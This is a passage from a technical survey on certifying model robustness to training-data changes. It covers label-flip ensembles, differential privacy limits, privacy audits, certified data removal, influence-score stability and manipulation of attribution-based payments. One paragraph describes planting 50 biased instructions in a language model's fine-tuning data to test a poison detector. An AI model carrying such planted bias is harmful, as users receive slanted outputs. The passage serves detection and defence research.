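An attacker who flips one label changes the probability of each possible set of noisy labels by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For k flips, the factor is at most 1.5ᵏ. If 0.7% of noisy training runs produce the wrong answer on the original data, then at most 0.7% × 1.5ᵏ do so after the attack. For ten flips this bound is 40%, so the majority answer cannot change. For 11 flips the bound is 61%, and this argument no longer works. Few sets of noisy labels reach the maximum factor, and a sharper calculation that accounts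 for this certifies more than 30 flips.

Nobody can train a model on every possible set of noisy labels, so the 0.7% figure has to come from a sample. If 1,000 models trained on noisy labels all give the same answer, the developers can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.7% of all such models would disagree, and the certificate holds with that same confidence.

In 2020 Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues removed this uncertainty for linear classifiers by calculating the average directly. However, the noise reduced accuracy. According to Levine and Feizi, the classifier got fewer than 60% of handwritten digits right, and most images could not be certified against even 200 label flips. Their own ensemble got 94% right and certified half the images against 645 flips. Another method adds noise to the training images instead of the labels. On 13,007 images of two digits, its largest certificate covered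 a total change of two pixels across the whole training set.

### Differential privacy

The factor of 1.5 in the label example is a special case of differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example has much effect on the probability of any outcome. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets A and B that differ in one example and every set S of possible models,

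P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in S) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. Flipping each label with probability 0.4 gives ε = ln 1.5, or about 0.4, and δ = 0, but protects only the labels. The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step. The proof of its guarantee doesn't require a convex loss.

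The definition also limits what k examples can do. Let p₀ be the probability of some bad outcome with the original data, and change the examples one at a time. After the first change, the probability is at most e^ε × p₀ + δ. After the second, it is at most e^ε times that limit, plus another δ. Continuing in this way gives

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The table shows this limit for an outcome that originally had a probability of 1%, with δ = 0.

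| Examples changed | Limit if ε = 0.1 | Limit if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 1.6% | Over 100% |
| 10 | 2.7% | Over 100% |
| 40 | 55% | Over 100% |
| 50 | Over 100% | Over 100% |

A limit above 100% rules nothing out. Applying the definition to the opposite outcome gives a slightly tighter limit, but for five examples at ε = 1 that limit is still 99.3%. At ε = 5, the formula's limit is above 100% for a single example. Differential privacy can therefore give a strong guarantee about one person's data while placing almost no limit on the effect of ten poisoned examples.

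The guarantee also applies to the training procedure's range of possible results, not to any particular model. If the bad outcome has a probability of 1%, one training run in a hundred produces it on average, even without an attack.

### Comparing the proof with an attack

An audit tests a privacy guarantee by attacking it. The auditor plants a distinctive example, called a canary, in the data for some training runs but not others, and then tries to tell from each model whether the canary was there. Suppose the auditor says "present" for 30% of the models trained with the canary and 5% of those trained without it. If ε were 1 and δ negligible, the rate for models trained with the canary could be at most e × 5%, or about 14%. The observed ratio of 30% to 5% means that ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8, ignoring sampling error.

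If the developers had proved that ε is at most 8, the true value would lie between 1.8 and 8. The audit can't narrow this range, because the proof may be loose or the attack may be weak. The attack gives a lower limit on the leakage and the proof gives an upper limit, just as a witness and a certificate do.

Sosnin and colleagues report that audits have found such gaps between the guarantees and what attackers achieve. They also say recent audits indicate that the privacy analyses are loose for methods that add noise to a model's predictions instead of its training. One reason for looseness is that differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, including ones far more sensitive to a single example than the dataset at hand.

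Training hundreds of models for an audit takes a lot of compute, so newer audits use many canaries in a single training run and try to guess which ones the run included. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) draws on influence functions to design such canaries. A poor influence estimate may weaken a canary and reduce the measured leakage, but it cannot invalidate the audit's lower limit.

### Certified removal

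*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses an influence-type update as part of a proof that an example has been deleted from a trained model. The resulting model must be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the example. For every set of possible models, the probabilities under deletion and retraining may differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A weaker version also allows a small failure probability δ.

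Parameters close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Suppose only one training example has a certain feature. A regularised linear model retrained without that example gives the feature a weight of exactly zero. If an approximate deletion leaves a weight of 0.001, the nonzero weight shows that the example was once there.

The method works for linear models with a smooth convex loss and a penalty on large parameters:

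1. During training, add a random linear term b · w to the loss, where w stands for the model's parameters.
2. When someone asks for an example to be deleted, take one Newton step towards the model without it.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the gradient of the remaining loss at the new parameters.
4. Add this limit to a running total, and retrain from scratch once the total exceeds a set budget.

The remaining gradient measures the error because it would be zero if the new parameters were exactly right. For the marks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the Newton step for deleting the 11 gives 3.5, where the gradient for the other four marks is zero. The plain influence estimate gives 3.8, where the gradient is 2.4. The loss on the remaining marks has a curvature of 8, which proves, without retraining, that the estimate is off by 2.4/8 = 0.3. In general, if the curvature is at least c everywhere, the distance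 to the retrained parameters is at most the size of the gradient divided by c.

The noise then hides the remaining gradient. If the update leaves a gradient of u, the new parameters exactly minimize the loss with b − u in place of the random term b. Anyone who sees only the parameters therefore cannot tell an imperfect deletion with noise b from perfect retraining with noise b − u. If the noise is spread widely enough, both values are almost equally likely, and the ratio of their probabilities determines ε.

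For one deletion from n examples, Guo and colleagues prove that the remaining gradient is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)).

Here C is the maximum size of any example's gradient, γ is the maximum rate at which the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With squared loss, γ is zero and no noise is needed. For logistic regression with suitably scaled features, C is 1 and γ is 1/4. With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.01, the limit is then 1 per deletion. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the total budget for ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 is about 2.3, so this limit allows only two deletions before retraining.

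A limit calculated from the actual data and update is much tighter. On handwritten digits, it was several orders of magnitude smaller and allowed correspondingly more deletions, although the true gradient was much smaller than even this limit. Deleting oddly shaped digits used up more of the budget than deleting typical ones because they had more influence on the model.

In a larger test, Guo and colleagues used a frozen network trained on public data to extract features from a million photographs of scenes, then trained linear classifiers on those features. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, while retraining took about two minutes.

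Certified removal can rely on one Newton step because the request specifies which example to delete. The developers only have to check the error for that example, not for billions of possible sets. But this does not certify robustness, since even a perfect deletion can still change the model's predictions.

### Models without a convex loss

The proof needs convexity for two reasons. First, when the loss is convex, the penalty guarantees a minimum curvature in every direction, which limits both the size of the Newton step and its error. Second, there is only one minimum, so a small gradient means the parameters are close to the retrained ones. In the a × b network, the gradient is also zero at (0, 0), which is not a minimum, so a zero gradient does not show that a deletion has worked. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as an unsolved problem, and Sosnin and colleagues warn that removal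 methods based on influence functions can give inaccurate certificates for non-convex models.

Developers can avoid the problem by applying deletion only to a linear final layer. The layers below it don't need to change if they were trained only on public data. If they were trained on private data, developers can use differential privacy for that training, and the ε and δ for the whole model are the sums of those for the two parts.

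Guo and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, with enough protection for ten deletions. Training the whole network privately meant dividing the privacy budget by ten, because the possible effect of deleting a group of examples grows with the group's size. At an ε of about 0.1, this network was only 22.7% accurate. Combining privately trained features with a final layer that supports data removal raised accuracy to 71.2%. Each deletion took 0.27 seconds, compared with more than an hour and a half for retraining.

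Another approach, called SISA, splits the data and trains a separate model on each part, much like a partition ensemble. To delete an example, the developers retrain only the model that used it. This makes the deletion exact, since they retrain without the example rather than approximating the effect of removing it, and it works with any kind of neural network. With 3,000 equal parts, one deletion takes about 1/3,000 of the original training computation. But many requests at once may require retraining most of the models, and each model still learns from only a fraction of the data.

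Abstract Gradient Training doesn't need convexity either, but it only certifies that a network's answers would stay the same after the deletions. It does not prevent someone who inspects the parameters from learning about the deleted data.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

The tools of differential privacy can also measure the effect of a particular set of examples. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) defines the influence of a set S by how easily someone could tell whether the training data included it.

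The definition compares two distributions of a measured result, such as the loss on a test case. One comes from repeated training runs with S and the other from runs without it. A person who sees one result and guesses which distribution it came from can make two kinds of error, wrongly saying that S was absent or wrongly saying that it was present. The f-influence of S is the curve that gives the lowest possible rate of the second error for each rate of the first.

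A curve is needed because the average effect can hide important differences. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of training runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but the first deletion is better for someone who will train once, and the second for someone who will train many times and keep the best model.

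Ranking examples by whole curves is awkward, so Panda and colleagues reduce each curve to a single number, μ. S has a Gaussian influence of μ if the two distributions are as hard to tell apart as two standard bell curves whose centres are μ apart. With a 5% rate of the first error, the best test correctly detects the absence of S 26% of the time if μ = 1 and 91% of the time if μ = 3. The sign of μ shows the direction of the effect. Panda and colleagues prove that the curve approaches this Gaussian form when training consists of many small, nearly identical steps, for much the same reason that the sum of many random numbers approaches a bell curve.

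Gaussian differential privacy uses the same curves but requires a limit that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Panda and colleagues measure the effect of one chosen S in one dataset, and state that their approach depends on the data and does not cover the worst case. On their ICLR poster, they write the definition as an inequality requiring that telling the distributions apart be at least as hard as telling apart the two bell curves. Proving this inequality would establish a limit on the influence of S, but their algorithm only estimates μ.

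Retraining hundreds of times would take too much compute, so the algorithm takes its data from a single run. At intervals during training, it compares the test case's gradient with the average gradient of a random batch that includes S, and does the same for a batch without S. It looks for the threshold that best separates the two lists of results and converts that threshold's error rates into μ. A second model, trained alongside the first, helps remove trends common to the results.

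This shortcut departs from the definition because the models train on S throughout, so the algorithm never uses a model that has not learned from S. The algorithm also tries many thresholds and keeps the largest μ, which tends to overstate the effect when the lists are short.

The scores were nevertheless much more consistent than those of older methods. In one test on handwritten digits, swapping the order of two training images and changing nothing else moved the influence function's score for one of them from 8.65 to 3.42. The new method's score moved only from 2.76 to 2.44. Across random seeds, the sets of examples that the new method selected had an average overlap of 0.94, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.57 for influence functions and 0.74 for TRAK.

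Panda and colleagues also added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20% of their ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for an existing method that averages gradient comparisons. One subtly biased story scored 2.64 with their method and 0.04 with the existing one, because the story had a strong effect at only a few points during training. The scores therefore help to find poison, but the ranking left up to 40% of the planted instructions outside its top 20%.

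## Proving that influence scores are stable

Training data usually change over time as people correct labels, withdraw records and add new ones. Anyone who uses influence scores to clean a dataset or pay its contributors wants the ranking to stay the same after small changes, and some researchers have tried to prove that it will. Such a proof applies only to the score, and doesn't show that the model is robust or that the score matches the effect of retraining.

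An influence score can be stable but inaccurate. If a model predicts the average of the marks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, which is 5, the influence estimate for removing the 11 is (5 − 11)/5 = −1.2, while the true effect is −1.5. If one of the other marks changes by up to 1, the average moves by at most 0.2, so the estimate stays between −1.24 and −1.16. This proves that the score is stable, but the true effect stays between −1.55 and −1.45, so the estimate understates the effect in every case. Stable scores also don't imply a robust model. If every mark rises by 3, the influence estimates don't change, but the prediction rises from 5 to 8.

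An influence score that ignores the data is as stable as a score can be. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) made this point in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* about related methods that explain a prediction by scoring parts of the input, such as pixels. The explanation that changes least when the input changes is a constant one, which they call "vacuous". They also found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can make it both more stable and more faithful to the model. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, stability and faithfulness are therefore not strictly opposed, but proving one does not prove the other.

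In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured both how stable rankings of training data were and how much removing the top-ranked data harmed the model. They trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks, ranked the tasks with four attribution methods, and retrained without the top tenth of each ranking. Rankings based on the similarity of internal representations had an average correlation of 0.70 between runs, but removing the top tasks did slightly less damage than removing random ones. TRAK's rankings had a correlation of 0.78, and removing the top tasks did barely more damage than random removal. An influence function's rankings had a correlation of 0.85, and removing the top tasks did about three times as much damage as random removal. For the other three methods, the difference from random removal was small enough to be chance.

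### Robust influence intervals

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) looks for an interval that contains an example's influence score under every small shift in the training data. It treats the data as a distribution, with equal weight on each example, and measures shifts by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest possible total of weight moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. Changing one of the five marks from 5 to 6 moves a fifth of the weight by 1, so the distance is 0.2. Raising all five marks by 0.2 gives the same distance.

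The perturbation set is a ball of radius ε, which contains every distribution within that distance of the training data. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the ordinary influence score on the actual data.
2. For each possible data point z, calculate how fast the score would change if a little weight moved to z. Call this rate S(z).
3. Find L, the steepest slope of S, which is also known as its Lipschitz constant.
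4. Report the interval from score − εL to score + εL.

Moving an amount of weight w over a distance d changes the score by at most about w × d × L, and the total change from all the moves is at most ε × L. For the 11, S(z) is (z − 5)/5, which has a slope of 0.2 everywhere, so the interval is −1.2 ± 0.2ε. A radius of ε = 0.2 gives −1.24 to −1.16, as before.

A larger ball also includes the data without the 11. Li and colleagues show that removing one of n examples shifts the data by at most D/n, where D is the largest distance between two data points. For the marks, this is 9/5 = 1.8. A ball of that radius gives an interval from −1.56 to −0.84, which contains the true effect of −1.5. They state a theorem that such an interval always contains the true effect in convex models if terms of order ε² are negligible, but they give no written proof.

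### Gaps in the convex result

The marks are an easy case because the average responds to every shift at a constant rate. In most models the rates in step 2 change as the data shift, which leaves an error that grows like ε². Li and colleagues give no upper limit on this error, so a user can't widen the interval to account for it.

The formula for S(z) also leaves out a term. When the parameters move, the curvature at each training example can change, which affects the score to the same order as the included terms. The missing term is zero for squared loss but generally not for logistic regression, so the formula's error there can grow like ε.

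The algorithm for finding L may also underestimate it, because it compares S at every pair of training examples and keeps the steepest slope, but S may be steeper elsewhere. In the earlier example of a line through the origin fitted to two points at (3, 3) and four at (1, −1), removing one high point lowers the line's slope by an estimated 0.149. The data occupy only two locations, so the algorithm can measure only the slope of S between them, which gives L = 0.195.

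Moving the other high point from (3, 3) to (3, 2) shifts a sixth of the data by a distance of 1, so ε is 1/6 and the interval runs from 0.116 to 0.181. But the line's slope becomes 11/22 = 0.5, and the estimate for the first high point becomes 3 × 1.5/22 = 0.205, which is outside the interval. The algorithm is therefore not sound, even for a regression with one coefficient and squared loss.

### Why ordinary distance fails for a network

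For neural networks, Li and colleagues apply the same idea to TRAK, where an example's features are its list of gradients. In the simplified version they use, the score of training example i is

φᵀQ⁻¹φᵢ,

where φ and φᵢ are the features of the test case and the training example. Q is the feature covariance matrix, which records how large each feature tends to be across the training set and how the features vary together.

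Suppose there are two unrelated features. The first is ±10 and the second is ±0.1, so their average squares are 100 and 0.01. If the test case and the training example both have features (10, 0.1), the score is 100/100 + 0.01/0.01 = 2. If the first feature grows by 0.1 in size across the rest of a large dataset, its average square rises to about 102 and its part of the score falls from 1 to 0.98. If the second grows by 0.1 instead, its average square rises to 0.04 and its part falls from 1 to 0.25.

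These two shifts are equal in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, so an interval has to allow for the worse one. The problem is much more severe in real networks, whose features are poorly conditioned (they vary far more in some directions than in others). In a ResNet-18 image network that Li and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the largest variance was about 271,000 times the smallest, and L was 77 million. They count a pair of training examples as certified if the intervals for their two scores don't overlap, because the order of the scores then can't change. With ordinary distance, they certified 0% of pairs.

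Their remedy is to measure each shift relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. The distance between two examples with features φ and φ′ becomes

√((φ − φ′)ᵀQ⁻¹(φ − φ′)).

In the example with two features, a change of 0.1 now counts as 0.01 in the first feature and as 1 in the second. With this distance, L is at most

2 × √s × √sᵢ × R.

Here s = φᵀQ⁻¹φ is the self-influence of the test case, and sᵢ is the self-influence of the training example. R is the square root of the largest self-influence in the training set. A training example's self-influence is essentially its leverage multiplied by the number of examples. In the experiment, L fell to about 1 million and the share of certified pairs rose to 68.7%.

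Self-influence was also good at finding labelling errors. Li and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training images, and the 20% with the highest self-influence contained 94.1% of the mislabelled ones. Their method uses gradients of the loss as features, and these tend to be large for mislabelled images, so this result is plausible whether or not the intervals are valid.

### What "certified" covers here

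Li and colleagues describe their intervals as "the first non-vacuous certified bounds for neural network attribution". They trained only the network's last linear layer, which has 5,130 parameters. The network's features had already been trained on another collection of photographs. The intervals treat these features as fixed, so they don't account for a shift in the data that would change the trained model and therefore the gradients.

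The paper proves the upper limit on L for shifts that keep every example within R of the origin on the new scale. But L describes only the first-order response of the score. The paper defines the interval as the score plus or minus εL, without proving that the score stays inside it.

A model with one feature shows that the score can fall outside the interval. Suppose the feature equals 1 for the test case and for every one of thousands of training examples. The score is 1 and L is 2, so a radius of 0.1 gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. If the feature falls to 0.9 in every training example except the one being scored, the shift is within the radius, but the score rises to about 1/0.81 = 1.23.

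The algorithm also caps the test case's self-influence at twice the largest value in the training set. Li and colleagues call this conservative, but it narrows the intervals for the most unusual test cases, whose scores are the least stable.

Li and colleagues plot the share of certified pairs against the radius, but they don't say which radius the 68.7% figure belongs to. The figure is hard to interpret without one, because at a radius of zero any method certifies every pair with different scores. The formula for L does limit how large the radius could have been. Unless the cap on self-influence applies, two intervals can separate only if ε is below 1/(2R). If the features vary in 1,000 directions, R is at least 32, so ε must be below about 0.016. The average example could then move by only about 1/2,000 of its typical length on the new scale.

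The TRAK scores are the same in both tests, but the new distance also changes which shifts the ball contains. For a given radius, the new ball extends about 520 times further in the direction where the features vary most than in the direction where they vary least. This is reasonable if future data will vary in the same ways as past data, but less reassuring if a new camera or an attacker changes something that hardly varied before.

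A proof that a ranking is stable does not show that the ranking is correct. Tong and colleagues found that TRAK doesn't preserve the exact order of the true effects. Li and colleagues checked their own ranking by removing the highest-scoring examples. On handwritten digits, this raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as random removal did. On CIFAR-10, it did not consistently lower accuracy, which they attribute to outliers and mislabelled images among the top examples.

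### A stability proof without neglected terms

*A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) had already proved a bound that holds for shifts of any size in the data distribution. It defines an example's value as the average gain in performance from adding it to a random dataset of random size. Suppose that replacing one of k training examples with another at distance d changes performance by at most c × d/k, for some constant c. Then shifting the distribution by ε in Wasserstein distance changes the value of any example by at most 2cε.

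This value is an average effect of training with the example rather than without it, so the bound applies to a real effect, not an approximation. However, estimating the value takes many training runs. Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that the learning method has the stability they need only for a family of regularised kernel models, not for deep networks.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) studies noise in the measured performance, such as from random seeds, rather than shifts in the data. It proves that one way of averaging an example's contributions over all subsets is the least sensitive to such noise within a standard family of methods. This family excludes constant scores, which Yeh and colleagues identified as trivially the most stable.

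### When someone wants the score to change

All these proofs assume that nobody interferes with the training procedure. But if scores determine payments, the people who train the model or supply the data may gain from changing the scores.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, show that whoever trains a model can alter its influence scores as desired by making small changes to the model, without changing the data. They used logistic regression on features from a pretrained image network. In an earlier version, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), they moved between 64% and 88% of the examples they targeted to the top of the ranking, depending on the dataset, while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. They also prove that, for some examples, no change to the model can alter the score.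 A robust influence interval doesn't protect against this kind of manipulation, because the data haven't shifted.

People who contribute data can also raise their own scores. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied ten participants who train a shared model without pooling their data. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the lowest-ranked participant raised its share of the credit from 5.5% to 16.8% and moved up to second place, while the model's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.6%. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the participant always moved up the ranking, and accuracy never fell by more than 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose in three of the nine, so some of the extra credit may have been deserved. The scores came from measured contributions to performance, not from influence functions, so a more accurate influence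 estimate would not solve the problem.

A company that pays for data may be able to lower its payments without cheating. In *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), a developer shares a fixed pool of money among the owners of the training texts that score highest for each output. Ordinary further training of a small language model cut the book authors' share by 62.5% under TRAK, from 72 cents in the dollar to about 27, and by 16.7% under LoGra, another gradient-based method. The developer needed no access to the scoring method. A language model acting as judge rated the output as closer to the authors' books than before. However, the small model's accuracy at predicting the next character in the authors' texts fell from 68% to 48%, so it had lost some of what it learned from them. The model had only 11 million parameters, and nobody yet knows how large the effect would be in a commercial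 one.

Keating and colleagues want designers to test each attribution-based payment scheme on the assumption that authors, companies and users all follow the rules while pursuing their own interests. They don't conclude that every such scheme must fail. The Swedish music rights society STIM already offers AI companies a licence that relies only partly on attribution. STIM divides the training fees equally among the licensed works, and pays for generated music according to which works influenced it. Its *License for AI services* requires companies to use an attribution provider that STIM has approved. STIM calls the technology "relatively new and untested", and where the scores are unreliable it will pay according to how the company used the works in training.

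## When an estimate tells more than a loose bound

Whether an influence estimate is good enough depends on its use. An error that would deprive an author of a payment may not matter to an engineer who treats the estimate as a lead and checks it by retraining. Researchers who study language models have little choice but to use estimates, because certificates for ordinary training exist only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters.

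### Estimates as leads

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked how a language model learns a grammatical pattern from sentences that do not contain it. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 patterns, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by how strongly each one supported the model's preference for grammatical test sentences over ungrammatical ones. From the sentences that did not contain the pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained with the same starting parameters and data order.

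For every pattern and all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the ranking had not just picked out sentences that help with every pattern. The largest falls mostly came from patterns the models had never learned well. On two of these, the original accuracy was 55% and 31%, when guessing would give 50%.

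This use required little assurance that any single score was right. The claim was that a group of 60,000 sentences matters more than a random group, and retraining was enough to settle it. Like Bae and colleagues, Dai and colleagues do not treat the scores as direct predictions of the results of retraining.

A failed estimate can also be informative. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* recounts a 2025 project in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues tried to make a language model less toxic. They ranked its training documents by estimated influence on toxic output. Removing the top 10% lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing documents worked poorly because one could rank highly for its common function words or for one odd token in a harmless passage. The researchers therefore scored individual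 tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless output, and penalised dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the text, during training. Toxicity on new prompts fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, and their output stayed about as fluent as before.

For that purpose, the researchers needed evidence that toxicity falls on average and that the models remain fluent. Tests of the retrained models can provide this evidence, but they cannot show that a model will never write a toxic sentence.

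*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues from such cases that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from, but that developers can identify a property that explains the ranking and test it on new data. A successful fix still doesn't confirm the explanation that led to it. The toxicity project leaves open whether the method works on another body of text, or whether it beats a toxicity classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used for influence scores is counted. The paper accepts that its position fails if selection rules derived from influence do not beat simpler ones on new text at equal total compute.

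*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers filter or reweight a language model's data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search beats gradient-based methods in some cases and loses in others on benchmarks that test whether a method can find known supporting examples. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong attributions could lead to unfair payments, undeserved blame or the removal of useful data. Someone who pays or blames a particular person needs that person's score to be right, and a good average over 60,000 sentences doesn't show that it is.

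### What a certificate adds

Rubinstein and Hopkins argue for certificates using two artificial datasets. In the first, the outcome rises with one feature, while a second feature equals 1 for about 1% of the samples and 0 for the rest. The trend stays positive no matter which 158 samples are removed. In the second dataset, they replace the zeros with carefully chosen small numbers. The few samples with a 1 now constrain the second coefficient. Without them, the regression can fit the outcome by giving the small numbers a large coefficient, which turns the trend negative.

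Removing a small set therefore reverses the second result, but AMIP and greedy search find only much larger sets. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that the output of most fast methods changes smoothly with the data, so it hardly differs between two datasets that look almost the same. An analyst who relied on those searches would judge the two results about equally robust.

Survey data are unlikely to contain such a trap by accident. When *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* examined data not designed to mislead, greedy search passed every test. Such traps matter more when someone has a motive to deceive. Sosnin and colleagues point out that some defences are trained to recognise poison from known attacks and may not work against new ones. Their own certificates assume an attacker who knows the model's design, starting parameters, training data and settings, and they cover every strategy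 within the perturbation set, including unknown ones.

This argument can be challenged over the perturbation set. A certificate for changed labels doesn't cover changed images, and Zhao notes that a guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural shifts in the data don't follow.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, raises a more sweeping objection. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large neural networks as unworkable in the long term, because a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, even interactions incidental to the behaviour in question. The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds is less critical in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling verification "an important part of our portfolio" but warning against over-claiming. Both discuss the behaviour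 of AI systems in general rather than the effect of training data, but certificates for training data face the same difficulty with worst-case interactions.

### A decision test

For a particular decision, four steps show whether an estimate or a certificate is enough:

1. Name the decision and the threshold at which it would change.
2. Check whether the certified range lies entirely on one side of the threshold. If it does, the certificate settles the matter, however loose it is.
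3. If the range includes the threshold, work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision, and look for evidence against an error that large.
4. If there is no such evidence, retrain to check, look for a tighter bound, or promise less.

The three examples below use invented numbers.

Suppose a company has 10,000 labelled photographs, about 5% of them with wrong labels, and time to inspect 300. Inspection pays for itself if at least 20% of the inspected labels are wrong, so inspecting photographs at random would lose money. The company ranks the labels by estimated influence and inspects 60 drawn at random from the top 300. It finds 24 errors, or 40%, which puts the share of errors in the top 300 between about 29% and 53% with 95% confidence. Since the whole range is above 20%, the company should inspect the other 240 in the top 300.

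A loose certificate would not help with this task. Suppose it proved that no label changes the test loss by more than 0.5 in either direction, while the estimated effects were all smaller than 0.03. Every label would then have the same certified range, and the company would have no reason to inspect one before another. If an influence score is wrong, the company wastes one inspection.

The second decision is whether to call a study's result fragile. The study has 2,000 participants, and the analyst will call the result fragile if removing 20 or fewer of them can reverse the sign of the main effect. The table shows three possible outcomes.

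| Smallest reversing set found | Certified minimum removal count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | Fragile |
| 60 | 26 | Not fragile |
| 60 | 8 | Unresolved |

In the first case, the certificate is very weak, but the witness is enough to answer the question. In the second, the true minimum is somewhere from 26 to 60, and every value in that range gives the same verdict.

In the third case, the analyst needs the estimate. Suppose the influence scores predict that a reversal would take 58 removals. The result would count as fragile only if that prediction overstated the true number almost threefold. Overstatement that large has occurred. In the study of incarceration that Freund and Hopkins re-examined, the reported 19% was more than three times the share they needed to remove. The analyst should therefore call the case unresolved and try a stronger search or a better proof.

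The third decision is whether a hospital can promise that changing k training records will not change a patient's diagnosis. Its model diagnoses a disease when a score is above 0, and this patient's score is 0.8.

| Records altered | Estimated largest fall in the score | Certified limit on the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The hospital can make the promise for five records because the certified limit, though six times the estimate, is still below 0.8. It can't make the promise for ten records. The estimate would have to be too small by a factor of four before the diagnosis changed, but it was too small by a factor of 5.5 in the example with six points and a line. An attacker would also look for records whose effect the estimate understates. The hospital could limit its promise to five records and have a doctor review any diagnosis without a certificate. Even then,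 the promise applies only to the training procedure that the certificate covers.

### Reporting both ends

For the second case in the study example, the analyst could report that removing a certain 60 participants reverses the sign, that removing any 25 or fewer does not, and that it is unknown whether removing any set of 26 to 59 would. Readers also need to know which changes to the data the certificate covers and whether the analyst refitted the whole analysis after each removal. A list of the 60 participants is useful too, since they might all come from one village or share a recording error.

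When the question is how large a change k removals can cause, the witness now gives the lower bound and the certificate gives the upper bound. Suppose the hospital retrains after the worst five-record attack it can find, and the score falls by 0.15. The largest possible fall is then between 0.15 and the certified limit of 0.6. The influence estimate of 0.1 can't serve as either bound, because it is neither a measured effect nor a proven limit.

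For linear regression, adding the certificate takes little time. OHARE took between 4 seconds and just over 9 minutes on one processor core for each of the 14 regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins audited. Memory is the main constraint, since the program stores three tables with an entry for every pair of observations. Rubinstein and Hopkins put the limit at about 30,000 observations.

When the gap is wide, at least one end must be loose, and the size of the gap sets a minimum on how loose. For the Nightlights study, the bracket runs from 29 to 110, a ratio of 3.8, so at least one of the two figures must differ from the true minimum by a factor of at least 1.9, the square root of 3.8. The gap does not show which one. In the four-point example, the witness was exact and the certificate was nearly 13 times too wide, while in the second artificial dataset of Rubinstein and Hopkins, the searches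 produced the loose figure.

A wide gap between bounds can come from poor optimisation rather than a fragile result. On the half-moons data, better optimisation made the certified intervals 22 times narrower in total, although the model and the possible attacks stayed the same. A range from 26 to 60 also does not make the midpoint, 43, the best guess, because the bounds do not show how likely the values between them are.

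### Weaker guarantees

An estimate that cannot prove anything about the worst case can sometimes support a narrower claim. For example, retraining a model without randomly chosen sets of data can show with high confidence that only a small share of such sets would reverse a result. This is informative about accidental losses only if the random sets resemble the data likely to be lost. If a clinic might withdraw from a trial and take its records, the analyst should remove whole clinics at random, because removing scattered patients could make the result look too stable.

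A theorem may also limit an estimate's error under stated assumptions, but it matters what happens if an assumption is false. The bounds from ACRE and OHARE stay true on badly behaved data, though they may become useless. The error limit of Giordano and colleagues is guaranteed only when its conditions hold. Some conditions are easy to check, such as a limit on the largest leverage in a linear regression. But for a large neural network, there is no practical way to find the smallest curvature of the loss across all the parameters that retraining might reach.

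### Formal estimates that remain open to revision

A more ambitious idea is to give estimates their own formal rules. Research on this covers mathematical claims and explanations of model behaviour in general. It does not measure the effect of training data, but it addresses the same problem of proofs that are valid but too loose to use.

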